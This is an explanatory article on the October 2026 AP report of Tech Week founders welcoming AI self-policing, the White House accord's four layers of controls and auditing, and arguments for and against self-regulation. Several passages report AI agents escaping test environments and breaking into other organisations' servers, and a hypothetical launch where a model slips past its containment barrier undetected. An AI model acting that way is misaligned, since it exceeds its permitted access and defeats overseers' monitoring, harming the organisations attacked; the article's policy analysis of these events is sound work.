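# AI self-policing and its welcome at San Francisco Tech Week, October 2026

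## What was reported from San Francisco Tech Week

Self-policing in artificial intelligence (AI) is an arrangement in which companies set, apply and check their own safety rules, and no outside body can compel or punish them. President Donald Trump asked the American AI industry to work this way in the autumn of 2026. On October 10, Garance Burke (2026) reported for the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, in *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* that technology founders and investors in San Francisco were delighted. Writing from Tech Week, an annual series of industry events, she described the city's restaurants as full of people "ebullient" about the White House's position on regulating AI, which she summed up as "don't do it."

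She set that enthusiasm beside two other developments. On September 29, Trump had brought technology executives to the White House to sign a voluntary, 308-word safety agreement. Under this accord, advanced AI companies should follow safety protocols and monitor their own progress through internal teams. The administration had not yet detailed how this would prevent what Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had called "bad things". She also judged that, after months of argument over AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that had meddled with government websites and healthcare data, the United States was further from governing AI than it had been a few years earlier.

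The accord concerns frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Tech Week draws a wider crowd, including founders of small companies and the venture capitalists who fund them in exchange for a share of ownership. Much of the federal policy this crowd was applauding took the form of executive orders, which are presidential instructions to federal agencies. A later president can revoke them, as Trump did with Joe Biden's order on AI risks on the first day of his second term. Hard law is stronger because a legislature or regulator makes the rules, and courts or agencies can enforce them with penalties. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, argues in the story that self-policing is no substitute for hard law.

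### One story in many outlets

AP sells its reporting to other news organizations, which often publish it under their own headlines. ABC News (2026) posted Burke's story early on October 10. The Canadian news channel CP24 ran it later that day, the Jamaica Gleaner on October 14, and The Vindicator, an Ohio newspaper, on October 17. Some added a subheading or changed the spelling.

KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) is the AP story with small edits, but it is the version most likely to be mistaken for separate local reporting because KQED is San Francisco's public broadcaster. KQED published it on October 11, crediting Burke and AP. Its editors changed the opening to say that Tech Week, which AP had described as "in full bloom", was coming to an end on Sunday. They also cut "AI" from "AI founders" in the first sentence and added a link to KQED's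 earlier coverage of OpenAI's agents. On both sites, the claim about jubilant founders comes from the same reporter's account. KQED appears to have published no report of its own from the week.

John Ruwitch of NPR, the national public radio network, covered the same crowd in *What are they saying about AI at San Francisco Tech Week?* (2026), which came out on the same day as AP's story. NPR's summary of his piece lists the opportunities that tech workers saw for their industry, their "mixed feelings about AI" and the cost of living in the Bay Area. Those mixed feelings differ from the ebullience in AP's story, but the two reports may well both be right, because a founder can be uneasy about the technology and still want Washington to leave it alone.

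Three days earlier, Cydney Hayes had described a queue in *The hottest club at Tech Week is a line* (2026), written for Gazetteer SF. There she found devoted fans of Anthropic, promotional coffee, free credits for AI models, and a man who called himself the "solo founder" of an AI advertising service. Her article gives a useful picture of who comes to Tech Week and what many of them come for, though it has little bearing on regulation.

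### Tech Week and Andreessen Horowitz

Tech Week (2026), the organizers' own site, describes it as a decentralized conference of hundreds of separate events, including hackathons, panels, dinners and community meetups. The conference has no main stage or central program. The San Francisco edition ran from October 5 to 11, 2026, and the Los Angeles edition began the next day. The site puts the previous year's attendance at more than 100,000 people across Boston, New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles. However, MIT Professional Education's *Boston Tech Week* (2026) dates the first Boston edition to May 2026, so either the list of cities or the year is wrong. The total also does not show San Francisco's attendance separately.

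Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, presents Tech Week and is also a top-tier sponsor. Tech Week's *2027 dates announced* (2026) lists 23 featured speakers for 2026, eight of whom work for the firm. Individual startups, companies and investors organize the events, and the 2026 hosts included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

In her AP story, Burke called the gatherings a "blitz of popup events organized by Andreessen Horowitz" and included among them the investment panel from which she drew much of her material. The firm organizes the week in the sense that it lends its name and money and runs the calendar, but this does not mean it hosted that panel or chose the speakers. Burke gave the panel's theme, "investing in the forefront", but did not name a host.

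She added, correctly, that the firm's head is a science and technology adviser to Trump. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026), published in March, names Marc Andreessen, who founded the firm with Ben Horowitz. The council's task is to advise the President and make recommendations, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on its launch. It can have up to 24 members, and Andreessen was one of the first thirteen. "Head" is a little loose, since the American Institute of Physics (AIP) gives his title as general partner.

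The council leans heavily toward business. AIP counted one university scientist on it, the physicist John Martinis, and considered the membership a striking departure from that of earlier administrations. Two of Andreessen's fellow members, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Lisa Su of its rival AMD, were with Trump in the East Room on September 29, as was David Sacks, one of the council's two chairs. All three are in the photograph that KQED printed with the story. Andreessen, a partner at the firm that presents Tech Week, therefore has a formal channel to the President, as do other executives whose companies have a stake in AI policy. This does not show that he influenced the accord or what anyone said at the panel.

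### The order of events

Maria Deutscher (2026) reported the signing in the technology press the next day, in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. The ceremony and Burke's story were eleven days apart.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, September 29 | Trump and technology executives sign the accord at the White House |
| Monday, October 5 | Tech Week opens in San Francisco |
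| Wednesday, October 7 | Panelists at an investment event praise the government's support for the industry |
| Thursday, October 8 | Three researchers say that OpenAI has fired them |
| Saturday, October 10 | AP publishes Burke's story; NPR publishes Ruwitch's report |
| Sunday, October 11 | Tech Week ends; KQED republishes the AP story |

Burke wrote that safety was "not top of mind" at the Wednesday event, and then turned to the three researchers, who had posted that fear and unclear rules were holding back safety work. The researchers spoke out a day after the panel, so its speakers were not dismissing their complaint. Reading the two passages together can still leave the impression that investors were celebrating while safety staff nearby lost their jobs.

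They had other reasons to think about safety. The accord was eight days old. In September an engineer had resigned from Anthropic and called for a pause in development, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had then echoed the call to slow down. Trump had answered on his social network that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. A panel on AI investment that said little about safety that week was passing over one of the main arguments in its own industry, and Burke was right to report this.

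### Quotation, observation and judgment

The story contains statements of quite different standing, and the headline runs them together.

The only speaker Burke quotes by name from the Wednesday event is Kyle Stanford, a research director at PitchBook, which sells information about private markets. He is not a founder or an investor. He told the audience that record federal defense spending had drawn a great deal of capital into defense technology. That remark is about the government as a customer, and an analyst could say the same under an administration that regulated AI strictly. In the quoted words, he did not mention regulation, the accord or safety. The named people who do address self-policing, Robinson above all, are critics of it, and they were not speaking for the Tech Week crowd.

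The reporter saw a crowded room and heard panelists praise the government's "bullish industry support". Founders and funders said that the hands-off approach would bring higher profits to companies building AI-powered defense and security systems. This is the story's most direct evidence for its headline, and it is a paraphrase of unnamed people. She was in the room, so there is no reason to doubt her account of its mood. But her paraphrase doesn't show how many people said this, whether they were on the stage or in the audience, or whether they raised regulation themselves or were answering a question about it.

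Supporting an industry, by buying its products or speaking up for it abroad, is also different from leaving its conduct alone. Defense companies can want a great deal of support, and by her account that is what the panel praised. According to the headline, founders cheered something more specific than either, Trump's calls for the industry to police itself on safety. Someone who is glad that Washington has no plans to regulate may have no opinion on whether frontier labs can check their own models, and in her account nobody at the panel discusses that question.

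Burke judges that the nation is further from governing AI than it was a few years before, and she says so in her own voice, without attributing the view to an official or an expert. In support, she cites Trump's repeal of the Biden order, the end of a requirement that developers share safety test results with the federal government, and a December 2025 order aimed at blocking AI regulation by the states, all of which are on the public record. Nothing that happened at Tech Week makes her judgment about national policy more or less likely to be true, so readers can assess it separately from her account of the mood in San Francisco.

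### What a few events can show about founders and investors

An event about investing in defense is a poor place to judge the mood of a whole industry. It mostly attracts people who expect or hope to make money from military and security products. Founders at such events are also often trying to raise money, so they have a reason not to sound pessimistic.

The rest of the week covered many other subjects. Silicon Valley Bank's *sf tech week 2026* (2026) lists 24 events between October 5 and 9, on subjects that include healthcare, financial technology, music, the legal profession and home maintenance. One was an evening about defense on October 6 for more than 200 founders, investors and national security leaders. Another was to feature true stories of AI agents going wrong. None of the descriptions mentions federal AI policy. The list is not a random sample of the week's hundreds of events,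 but it suggests that a reporter who attended a different event on Wednesday could have come away with a different story.

Opinion in the industry had also been divided a few months earlier. In late June, The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), drawing on reporting by Politico, described executives at frontier AI companies who now wanted formal rules. They had faced export controls and restrictions on their models with little warning, and they considered the administration's improvised oversight more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. This evidence is also limited, because the report doesn't say how many executives held this view and it predates the accord by three months. The accord may have given some of them the predictability they wanted.

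Still, it points to a division among "founders and investors." A frontier lab that the government can stop from releasing a model has reason to want settled rules. For a startup selling drones or military software, and for the fund that backs it, the main immediate concern is whether the Pentagon will buy. Burke's evidence from the panel comes from the defense side. It is decent evidence that some people there welcomed the administration's approach, expected to profit from it and were happy to say so in front of a reporter a week after the accord, but it doesn't show how many founders across the industry agreed with them. Since the reason they gave was commercial, their welcome also has no bearing on whether companies will police themselves well.

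## What the White House accord asks companies to do

On September 29, Trump published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on Truth Social, his social network. It describes how companies should police themselves in one page, with a second page for signatures. The title is a little misleading because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, a newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that the accord uses the term for AI in general because Trump prefers it. He ordered federal agencies the same day to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". The accord therefore applies to models that companies are training and selling now.

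### The signers and the clause on later laws

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists six executives who signed along with Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Brockman is OpenAI's president, and Altman, its chief executive, was giving the keynote at the company's developer conference that day. Musk's company appears as xAI in reports of the signing and as SpaceX, his rocket company, in reports of what the signers agreed in December.

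Microsoft and Amazon, which train their own models and sell access to other companies' models, are not on the list. The startups that filled Tech Week are not on it either. A founder who builds a drone or an advertising service on another company's model has not promised anything, so most of the people Burke heard welcoming the hands-off approach would not have to do any of the policing.

In Mascellino's paraphrase of one clause, it may eventually make sense to codify the measures in law, but the signers commit to them regardless. The accord refers to "laws or regulations", which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called vague, though he thought the reference preserved the possibility of a tougher federal regime. The clause doesn't commit Congress to anything, but it means the companies can't say they are waiting for a law before they act. People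 at the ceremony already differed over what should come next. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### Four layers of control

The core of the accord is a list of four "layers of controls and auditing", each of which checks the one before it.

The accord asks companies to begin with internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they are aligned, meaning whether they pursue the aims their developers intended. These controls should cover risks including cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. For example, a company might repeatedly test during training how much useful help a model gives to someone trying to make a pathogen. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.

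These controls should operate during training as well as after release. Controls that began at release would have missed several of the incidents that led up to the accord, because those happened in testing. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without authorization. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

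An internal team should then check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes the problems they reveal. The people who build a safeguard are badly placed to judge it, so giving that job to colleagues has some value, although those colleagues work for the same chief executive and want the same products to succeed.

The accord next asks for an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are working. An auditor normally compares what a company does with a written standard, while an evaluator tests the model itself. Either could satisfy the accord. If a company sets itself an undemanding standard, its controls can pass an audit and the model can still be dangerous. The signers agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so an auditor hired early may have little to compare a company's controls with except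 the company's own rules.

Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors should oversee the whole arrangement. In American corporate practice, independent directors do not work for the company and have no significant business ties to it. The committee receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from internal and external auditors, and it must ensure that problems get fixed. This may be the most useful part of the accord, because those teams and auditors can report problems to the board without going through the chief executive.

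The design resembles the oversight of corporate finances. Public companies in the United States have controls over their accounts, internal auditors who test those controls, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of the board. Jay Clayton, who now leads the administration's work on the accord, chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces those arrangements, during Trump's first term. The comparison makes the accord look more serious than its length suggests, but financial auditing in the United States is backed by statutes, a regulator and the threat of prosecution, which the accord lacks.

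Burke's Tech Week story mentions the accord's safety protocols and internal teams but leaves out the external auditor and the board committee. The Associated Press' earlier story about the signing, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), refers to both internal and external reviews. A reader who saw only the Tech Week story would think the companies had promised less outside scrutiny than they had.

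### Self-policing and its alternatives

An accord with an outside auditor still counts as self-policing unless someone outside can punish the company or force it to change course. A company that pays a consultant to inspect its work, for example, is still policing itself if it can ignore the findings without consequence.

In audited self-regulation, companies or their trade body still write the rules, but an outside body checks compliance and its verdict has a consequence that the company does not control. It might withhold a certificate that customers insist on, or publish an adverse finding. (Lawyers sometimes use the term more narrowly, for schemes in which a government agency delegates rulemaking to a private body and supervises it.)

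Industry and government can also write rules together, and American stockbrokers work under something close to this. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that brokerage firms must join, drafts the rules and can fine or expel those who break them. The SEC approves the rules and supervises the body. Under hard law, by contrast, companies may lobby and comment, but a legislature or regulator makes the final decision.

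| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who judges compliance | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-policing | The company | The company, or someone it hires | Whatever the company chooses |
| Audited self-regulation | The company or its industry | An outside body | A lost certificate or a published adverse finding |
| Rules written jointly with government | Industry and a public agency | Either or both | Sanctions with the agency's backing |
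| Hard law | A legislature or regulator | Regulators and courts | Fines, bans or prosecution |

The accord belongs in the first row, near the boundary with the second. Its auditor is external and supposed to be independent, which is more than self-policing requires. However, the auditor reports to the company's own board, and a bad report has no automatic consequence. Basu similarly wrote that the accord "formalizes industry self-regulation" as Washington's response to a run of safety failures. The companies could move it into the second row without any new law by agreeing on one standard and publishing their auditors' findings.

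The accord also slightly resembles jointly written rules, since Trump signed it and his officials later agreed on dates with the companies. But helping to arrange a promise does not give officials the power to enforce it, and this administration did not want that power. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance spoke at the ceremony in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

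### What "morally binding" means

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The comparison is poor because a constitution creates offices with powers and usually courts that can hold officials to it.

The phrase means that someone who makes a serious promise owes it to the people who received it, and they may fairly complain if it is broken. The six companies made their promise publicly to the President and, since all of them signed the same page, to one another. Those most exposed to a failure, such as a hospital whose network a model might break into, received no direct promise. But the accord is presumably for their benefit, so on a generous reading the companies owe them a duty too.

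The accord creates no legal duty. An American court would normally enforce a promise as a contract only if it found definite terms, an exchange of some kind and an intention to be legally bound. The accord is voluntary, and most of its terms are too general for a judge to apply. A member of the public could not sue to make Meta hire an auditor, even though Zuckerberg signed the accord saying it should. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), published by Political Wire, quotes the news outlet Semafor calling it a "nonbinding accord".

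A company that breaches the accord mostly faces blame. Blame matters to companies that want customers to trust them, although Newsweek's commentary, as *Media Monitor* (2026) summarized it, held that morality was perhaps the last word one would associate with corporate boardrooms. The President's displeasure may matter more. Frontier labs had already faced export controls and sudden restrictions on their models in 2026, so their executives know that the government can hurt them. But that threat has no fixed connection to the accord, since an administration could overlook a serious breach by a company it liked or punish a company that had kept every promise.

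The accord could acquire legal force in one way, through American laws that penalize companies for deceiving consumers and investors, even about things they had no duty to do. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it signed, and Basu noted that its leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If a company told investors that an independent auditor had approved its controls when no auditor had, it could face a securities case for the false statement. A company that truthfully said it had not yet hired an auditor would have broken its moral promise but not the law.

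### A hypothetical launch

The following case is invented. A lab that signed the accord plans to release a new model on March 8, 2027. By then it has an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee. On March 1 the auditor tests the barrier that should keep the model from entering outside systems without permission. The model gets past it in 6 of 50 attempts, and the monitoring system misses 4 of those 6.

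The engineers who run the barrier will probably hear about the failure first, because the auditor needs their help to reproduce it. The internal team should hear too, and the board committee is entitled to a report. But the accord has no timetable for reporting, and a committee that meets every few months might not see the result until after the launch. Nobody outside the company has a right to the result, so the government, the other five signers and the lab's customers would learn of the failure only if the lab told them or somebody leaked it. The auditor's contract might well forbid the auditor to disclose it.

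The chief executive or the full board can delay the launch. The committee can too if the board has given it that authority, which varies by company. OpenAI announced in 2024 that its board's safety committee could hold back a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Under the accord, a committee must ensure that problems get fixed, and a conscientious one would conclude that the launch has to wait. Another might decide that the fix could come in an update two weeks later, as often happens with ordinary software. The auditor can object or resign, but the release does not require its approval.

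If the lab releases the model on March 8 as planned, it breaks the accord. It promised to ensure that its models would not enter systems in unintended ways, and it knows that this one can. If the faulty control had concerned biological threats, even the breach would be debatable, because the commitment there is to monitor the risk. The accord provides no consequence in either case. If the model later breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital can sue and regulators can use their existing powers, but they could have done so without the accord. The audit might help them, because a written warning dated a week before launch is strong evidence that the lab knew of the danger. It also gives a company lawyer who sees it a good reason to ask for a delay.

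Something like the first half of this case has already happened. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's reporting line to the board is a sensible response, but OpenAI already had a board safety committee, so having one is evidently not enough to make executives act on a warning.

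If Congress had put the same four layers into a statute with penalties, it could have modeled the reporting rules on securities law. When a public company's auditor finds a serious illegal act and the managers do not deal with it, the auditor must report to the full board. The board then has one business day to notify the SEC. If it does not, the auditor must send its report to the SEC within another business day, even if the auditor resigns.

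With rules like these, the auditor would tell the lab's managers and the committee about the failure on Monday, March 1. If they had done nothing by Wednesday, it would report formally to the full board, which would have until Thursday to notify the regulator. If the board didn't, the auditor would have to send the report itself by Friday. The regulator would then know about the failure three days before launch and, if the statute allowed, could order the lab to wait. A chief executive who went ahead anyway would risk a fine for the company and possibly prosecution. Keeping quiet would now be dangerous for the auditor as well as for the public.

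A law would not guarantee a better result. If the fine were smaller than the revenue from launching on time, the lab might pay it. A regulator without enough technical staff might not be able to judge the auditor's tests in three days. Auditors can also fail even when the law threatens punishment. The energy company Enron had an outside auditor and an audit committee, and fraud was already a crime, but its accounts were false for years before it collapsed in 2001. The most dependable difference under the statute is that somebody outside the company would find out in time to act.

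### What had happened by December 2026

In October the White House announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI risks chaired by Clayton, now Director of National Intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) names Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson as vice chairs. In 2025 Michael became the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, Kupor became director of the federal personnel office, and Ferguson became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. Kupor was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

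The force appears to have published neither a report nor a complete list of its members by December 6. Its most visible work has been getting dates from the companies. It met with them on December 3, and the three vice chairs attended, as did Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Semafor's Ashley Gold reported the result that day, and the White House posted the commitments that evening from one of its accounts on X, which Musk owns.

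| Deadline | What each company has committed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have the board's independent committee meet and check compliance |

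The dates were progress, because the September text had none. Outsiders can now check at least one promise, the public roadmap, on a particular day. But Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, pointed out that companies still face no penalty for missing a date. The commitment on board committees is also weaker than the others, because a company only has to "aim" to hold the meeting.

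The dates are also in an odd order, since each company is to hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess. There may be a good reason for this, as an experienced auditor could help a company write better standards. But the auditor would then be judging rules it had helped draft, and accountants try to avoid that position because it makes them reluctant to find fault.

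No deadline had passed by December 6, so no company was late. None of the six appears to have publicly named an auditor under the accord by then, or announced a new board committee to carry it out. Some may use committees they already have. As Stan noted, the accord also sets no date by which the auditors must finish their work. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, give it no access to a model until the summer, and still meet the deadline for hiring one.

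## The arguments for letting AI companies police themselves

The accord has no penalties because the administration did not want any. People in government and the industry had made four main arguments for that choice: rules burden small companies most, delay would give China the lead in AI, companies understand their systems better than regulators do, and customers, investors and courts already punish companies for unsafe products.

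Speakers at Tech Week made very few of these arguments. Burke heard them look forward to profits, which give them a reason to like the policy but don't show that it is safe. Andreessen and Horowitz made the claim about small companies in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), which they posted on their firm's website two years before the accord. Burke attributes the China argument to Trump. In her account, nobody at the panel discussed whether companies know best or whether the market would discipline them.

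| Claim | Where it comes from | Closest remark reported from the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Rules burden small companies most | Andreessen and Horowitz | A hands-off policy will raise profits at defense and security companies |
| Delay would hand the lead to China | Trump | None |
| Companies understand their systems best | An assumption behind the accord, and a standard point in the economics of regulation | None |
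| Customers, investors and courts punish unsafe products | A standard point in law and economics | None |

### The burden on small companies

Andreessen and Horowitz use "Little Tech" to mean startups, as opposed to the established companies of Big Tech. They call bad government policies "the #1 threat" to Little Tech. A startup, they argue, starts from scratch and at almost every disadvantage, because its established rivals have better-known brands, more customers and more money. Those rivals, once startups themselves, also use their influence in government to obtain "a wall of laws and regulations" that newcomers cannot climb. Economists call this regulatory capture. The two investors say it has produced government-backed monopolies and cartels in one market after another, followed by stagnation.

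They then argue that a policy that hurts startups weakens the United States, because startups lead American technology and technology supports the economy and the armed forces. They say their firm backs politicians who support Little Tech and opposes those who don't, regardless of their party or their views on other subjects.

Their main evidence of stagnation is that productivity has grown more slowly since the 1970s, despite computers and the internet. This is weak support for a claim about regulatory capture, because economists have offered many other explanations. The narrower claim, that rules cost small companies proportionately more, is much stronger, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If lawyers, paperwork and audits cost $1 million a year, they take up a tenth of a startup's $10 million budget, but only a ten-thousandth of a large company's $10 billion budget.

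Europe's privacy law offers some evidence that this matters. In a 2022 working paper, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues estimated that the law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store. The number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Some of the lost apps probably had little value, but the economists estimated that consumers ended up considerably worse off.

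Lawmakers can exempt small companies by setting a size threshold, so the burden of regulation on those companies is not a reason to let Google or OpenAI check themselves. California's frontier AI law of 2025, for example, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Most of the startups at Tech Week do not train frontier models, and a law that applied the accord's four controls to the six signers would not require a drone company to hire an auditor.

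Defenders of the claim can reply that thresholds change, that a successful startup eventually crosses them, and that startups still suffer indirectly when the labs whose models they use raise prices or delay releases. These points are all true to some extent, but an outside audit costs little compared with training a frontier model, so its indirect cost to startups would probably be small.

The warning about capture is a better criticism of the accord than a defense of it. Six of the industry's most powerful companies have agreed to meet and set standards, and their accord raises the possibility of turning its measures into law. If Congress adopted what they had written, startups would have to follow rules drafted by their biggest competitors. A small company would have a better chance of being heard at a public hearing on a bill than in meetings it wasn't invited to.

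Andreessen and Horowitz said they supported Trump's 2024 campaign because he was friendly to Little Tech, but some critics doubt that startups were ever their reason. In June, as AI executives complained about the administration's sudden restrictions, Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) argued that the two men had wanted access and power all along. Their firm has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, neither of which is a small company. That is a good reason not to treat them as neutral spokesmen for startups, but their motives don't affect whether fixed costs hurt small companies.

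### The race with China

On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to hold back a technology that he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution. "We can't stifle it," he said, a quote that Kinnard (2026) used as her headline. He described AI as a contest between the United States and China with one winner and no second place. The argument is that AI will bring economic and military power, and that American rules slow down American companies but not Chinese ones, so each month of delay that a regulator adds gives China a month's advantage.

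Whether a rule would threaten the American lead in AI depends largely on the size of that lead and how much time the rule would take. Trump says the United States is "leading by a lot". If he is right, the country could accept some delay and still be ahead. Many safety checks would also cause little delay, because an auditor can test a model while the company is still training it.

A supporter of Trump's view could reply that even a one-month review could set a company back a whole generation of models. Robinson, the former OpenAI safety leader, told Burke that "the time between model generations is measured in weeks". But Robinson drew nearly the opposite conclusion from this pace. He worried that labs faced serious safety problems in the near term, and short intervals between models leave little time to solve them.

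A more serious problem with the China argument is that it also applies to voluntary caution. A lab that holds back a model for a month because its own safety team is worried loses as much time as one that waits a month for a regulator. Anyone who thinks the country cannot accept the delay should also oppose companies policing themselves. A defender would have to answer that companies will choose their delays more wisely than officials would. That may be true, but the China argument then depends entirely on the claim that companies understand their systems best.

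Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, raised another objection when the Associated Press asked experts about the accord. He thinks the race drives frontier developers to make unsafe decisions and that the American public bears the consequences. He called for "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics". On this view, a safety rule slows companies down, but each of them can also be sure that its American rivals have to take the same precautions.

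It would not give them that assurance about Chinese rivals, and here Trump has a point. An agreement between the two governments could help, but each would worry about the other cheating. In September they agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, but Trump made clear that he did not want to go much further: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

### Who understands the systems best

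Developers can examine training data, internal logs and models that nobody outside the company has seen, while a regulator mostly sees what the developers choose to hand over. Developers also learn sooner when something changes. A detailed rule that suits this year's models may require useless tests next year, and staff who have to run those tests have less time to invent better ones.

Trump implicitly relied on a similar argument when he told reporters that the executives "understand that they have to self-police". Shri Narayanan, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Southern California, gave the Associated Press the most sympathetic expert view of the accord. He saw it as an attempt to balance regulation against the freedom that innovation needs, and he pointed out that companies also innovate in making models safer and more secure. This point is serious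 because people at the labs developed many of the current methods for monitoring AI agents, and a law that fixed those methods in place could discourage better ones.

However, a lab may understand how a system works without wanting to restrain it. Robin Jia, an assistant professor of computer science at the same university, was skeptical of putting so much faith in self-policing because it requires the labs' intentions to match the public interest. He cited the year's hacking incidents and warned that as models improved, "the consequences of such things are only going to get greater".

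Technical knowledge also doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much danger other people should accept. In *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) quote Altman as saying OpenAI believes "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Most people accept a similar bargain with cars. But an OpenAI engineer who could predict exactly how often the company's agents would break into a hospital would have no special authority to decide how many break-ins were tolerable, and the hospital would want a say in that decision.

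Defenders can answer that regulators have bad incentives of their own. An official who approves a dangerous model faces public blame, but nobody notices if the same official delays a useful one for a year. A company might not survive a disaster caused by its model, so its managers have a strong reason to be careful. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supplied a good deal of evidence that helps show whether that reason is strong enough.

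### OpenAI's summer and the model it held back

In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing ground and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which released a detailed report in late August. The agents had been looking for information they needed for a task, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

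OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the break-in and letting outsiders study it. But the agents were in a test, where a developer has more control over a model than it will have later, and OpenAI's safeguards still failed to keep them away from another company's servers. The case is evidence against relying on self-checking to prevent harm, and it supports outside checking because METR gave the public a detailed account from someone other than the company at fault. However, OpenAI had invited METR, and a company with more to hide might not have done so.

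On September 28, the day before the White House ceremony, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The News International's *Tech CEOs meet Trump as AI slowdown calls intensify* (2026) identified the model as GPT-6.1 Astra. Altman told CNBC the next day that "we are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". He said the company had to be able to make very confident safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for its intended use. OpenAI had also paused training of its latest models after agents probed government sites in unexpected ways, according to earlier coverage linked from KQED's version of Burke's story.

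OpenAI's halt is the best evidence of the year for self-checking. The company gave up revenue and time while its rivals were still releasing models, and no law required it to. A regulator might not have known enough to order the same halt on the same day.

It is less clear how strongly the decision supports self-policing. OpenAI made it after a summer of embarrassing incidents and a day before its president joined Trump at the White House, when another failure would have been unusually damaging. People outside the company could not examine the problem or judge whether OpenAI had fixed it before going ahead. The halt is good evidence that a frontier lab can stop itself under close public scrutiny, but there is less reason to expect the same decision when public attention is low and a competitor is about to launch.

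### Robinson and the fired researchers

David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 launches during his three and a half years at OpenAI, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, its rules for judging whether a model is dangerous and what safeguards it needs. On October 3, two days before Tech Week opened, he explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned.

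Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a product, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him accepting that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but arguing that the method "guarantees periodic failures" and that these grow as the systems become more capable. Trial and error suits ordinary software because a company can usually withdraw a bad release before it does lasting damage, but an agent that can get into other organizations' systems may do such damage before the company can withdraw it.

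Hashim and Irwin report that Robinson wants frontier labs to take as much care as a nuclear plant or a major airport, planning slowly and keeping several safeguards in place so that one person's mistake cannot lead to a disaster. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but complained that OpenAI sprints from one launch to the next and so cannot take the care he thinks it needs. In an NPR interview a week later, he again called OpenAI's culture broken (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

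The essay and his remark to Burke differ a little in emphasis. In the essay, he wanted the debate to go beyond particular rules and new laws to the culture of the companies. He told Burke that labs policing themselves "is no substitute for hard law." The two positions are compatible. The American nuclear plants and airlines he uses as a comparison have both cultures of caution and federal regulators who can shut a reactor or ground an aircraft.

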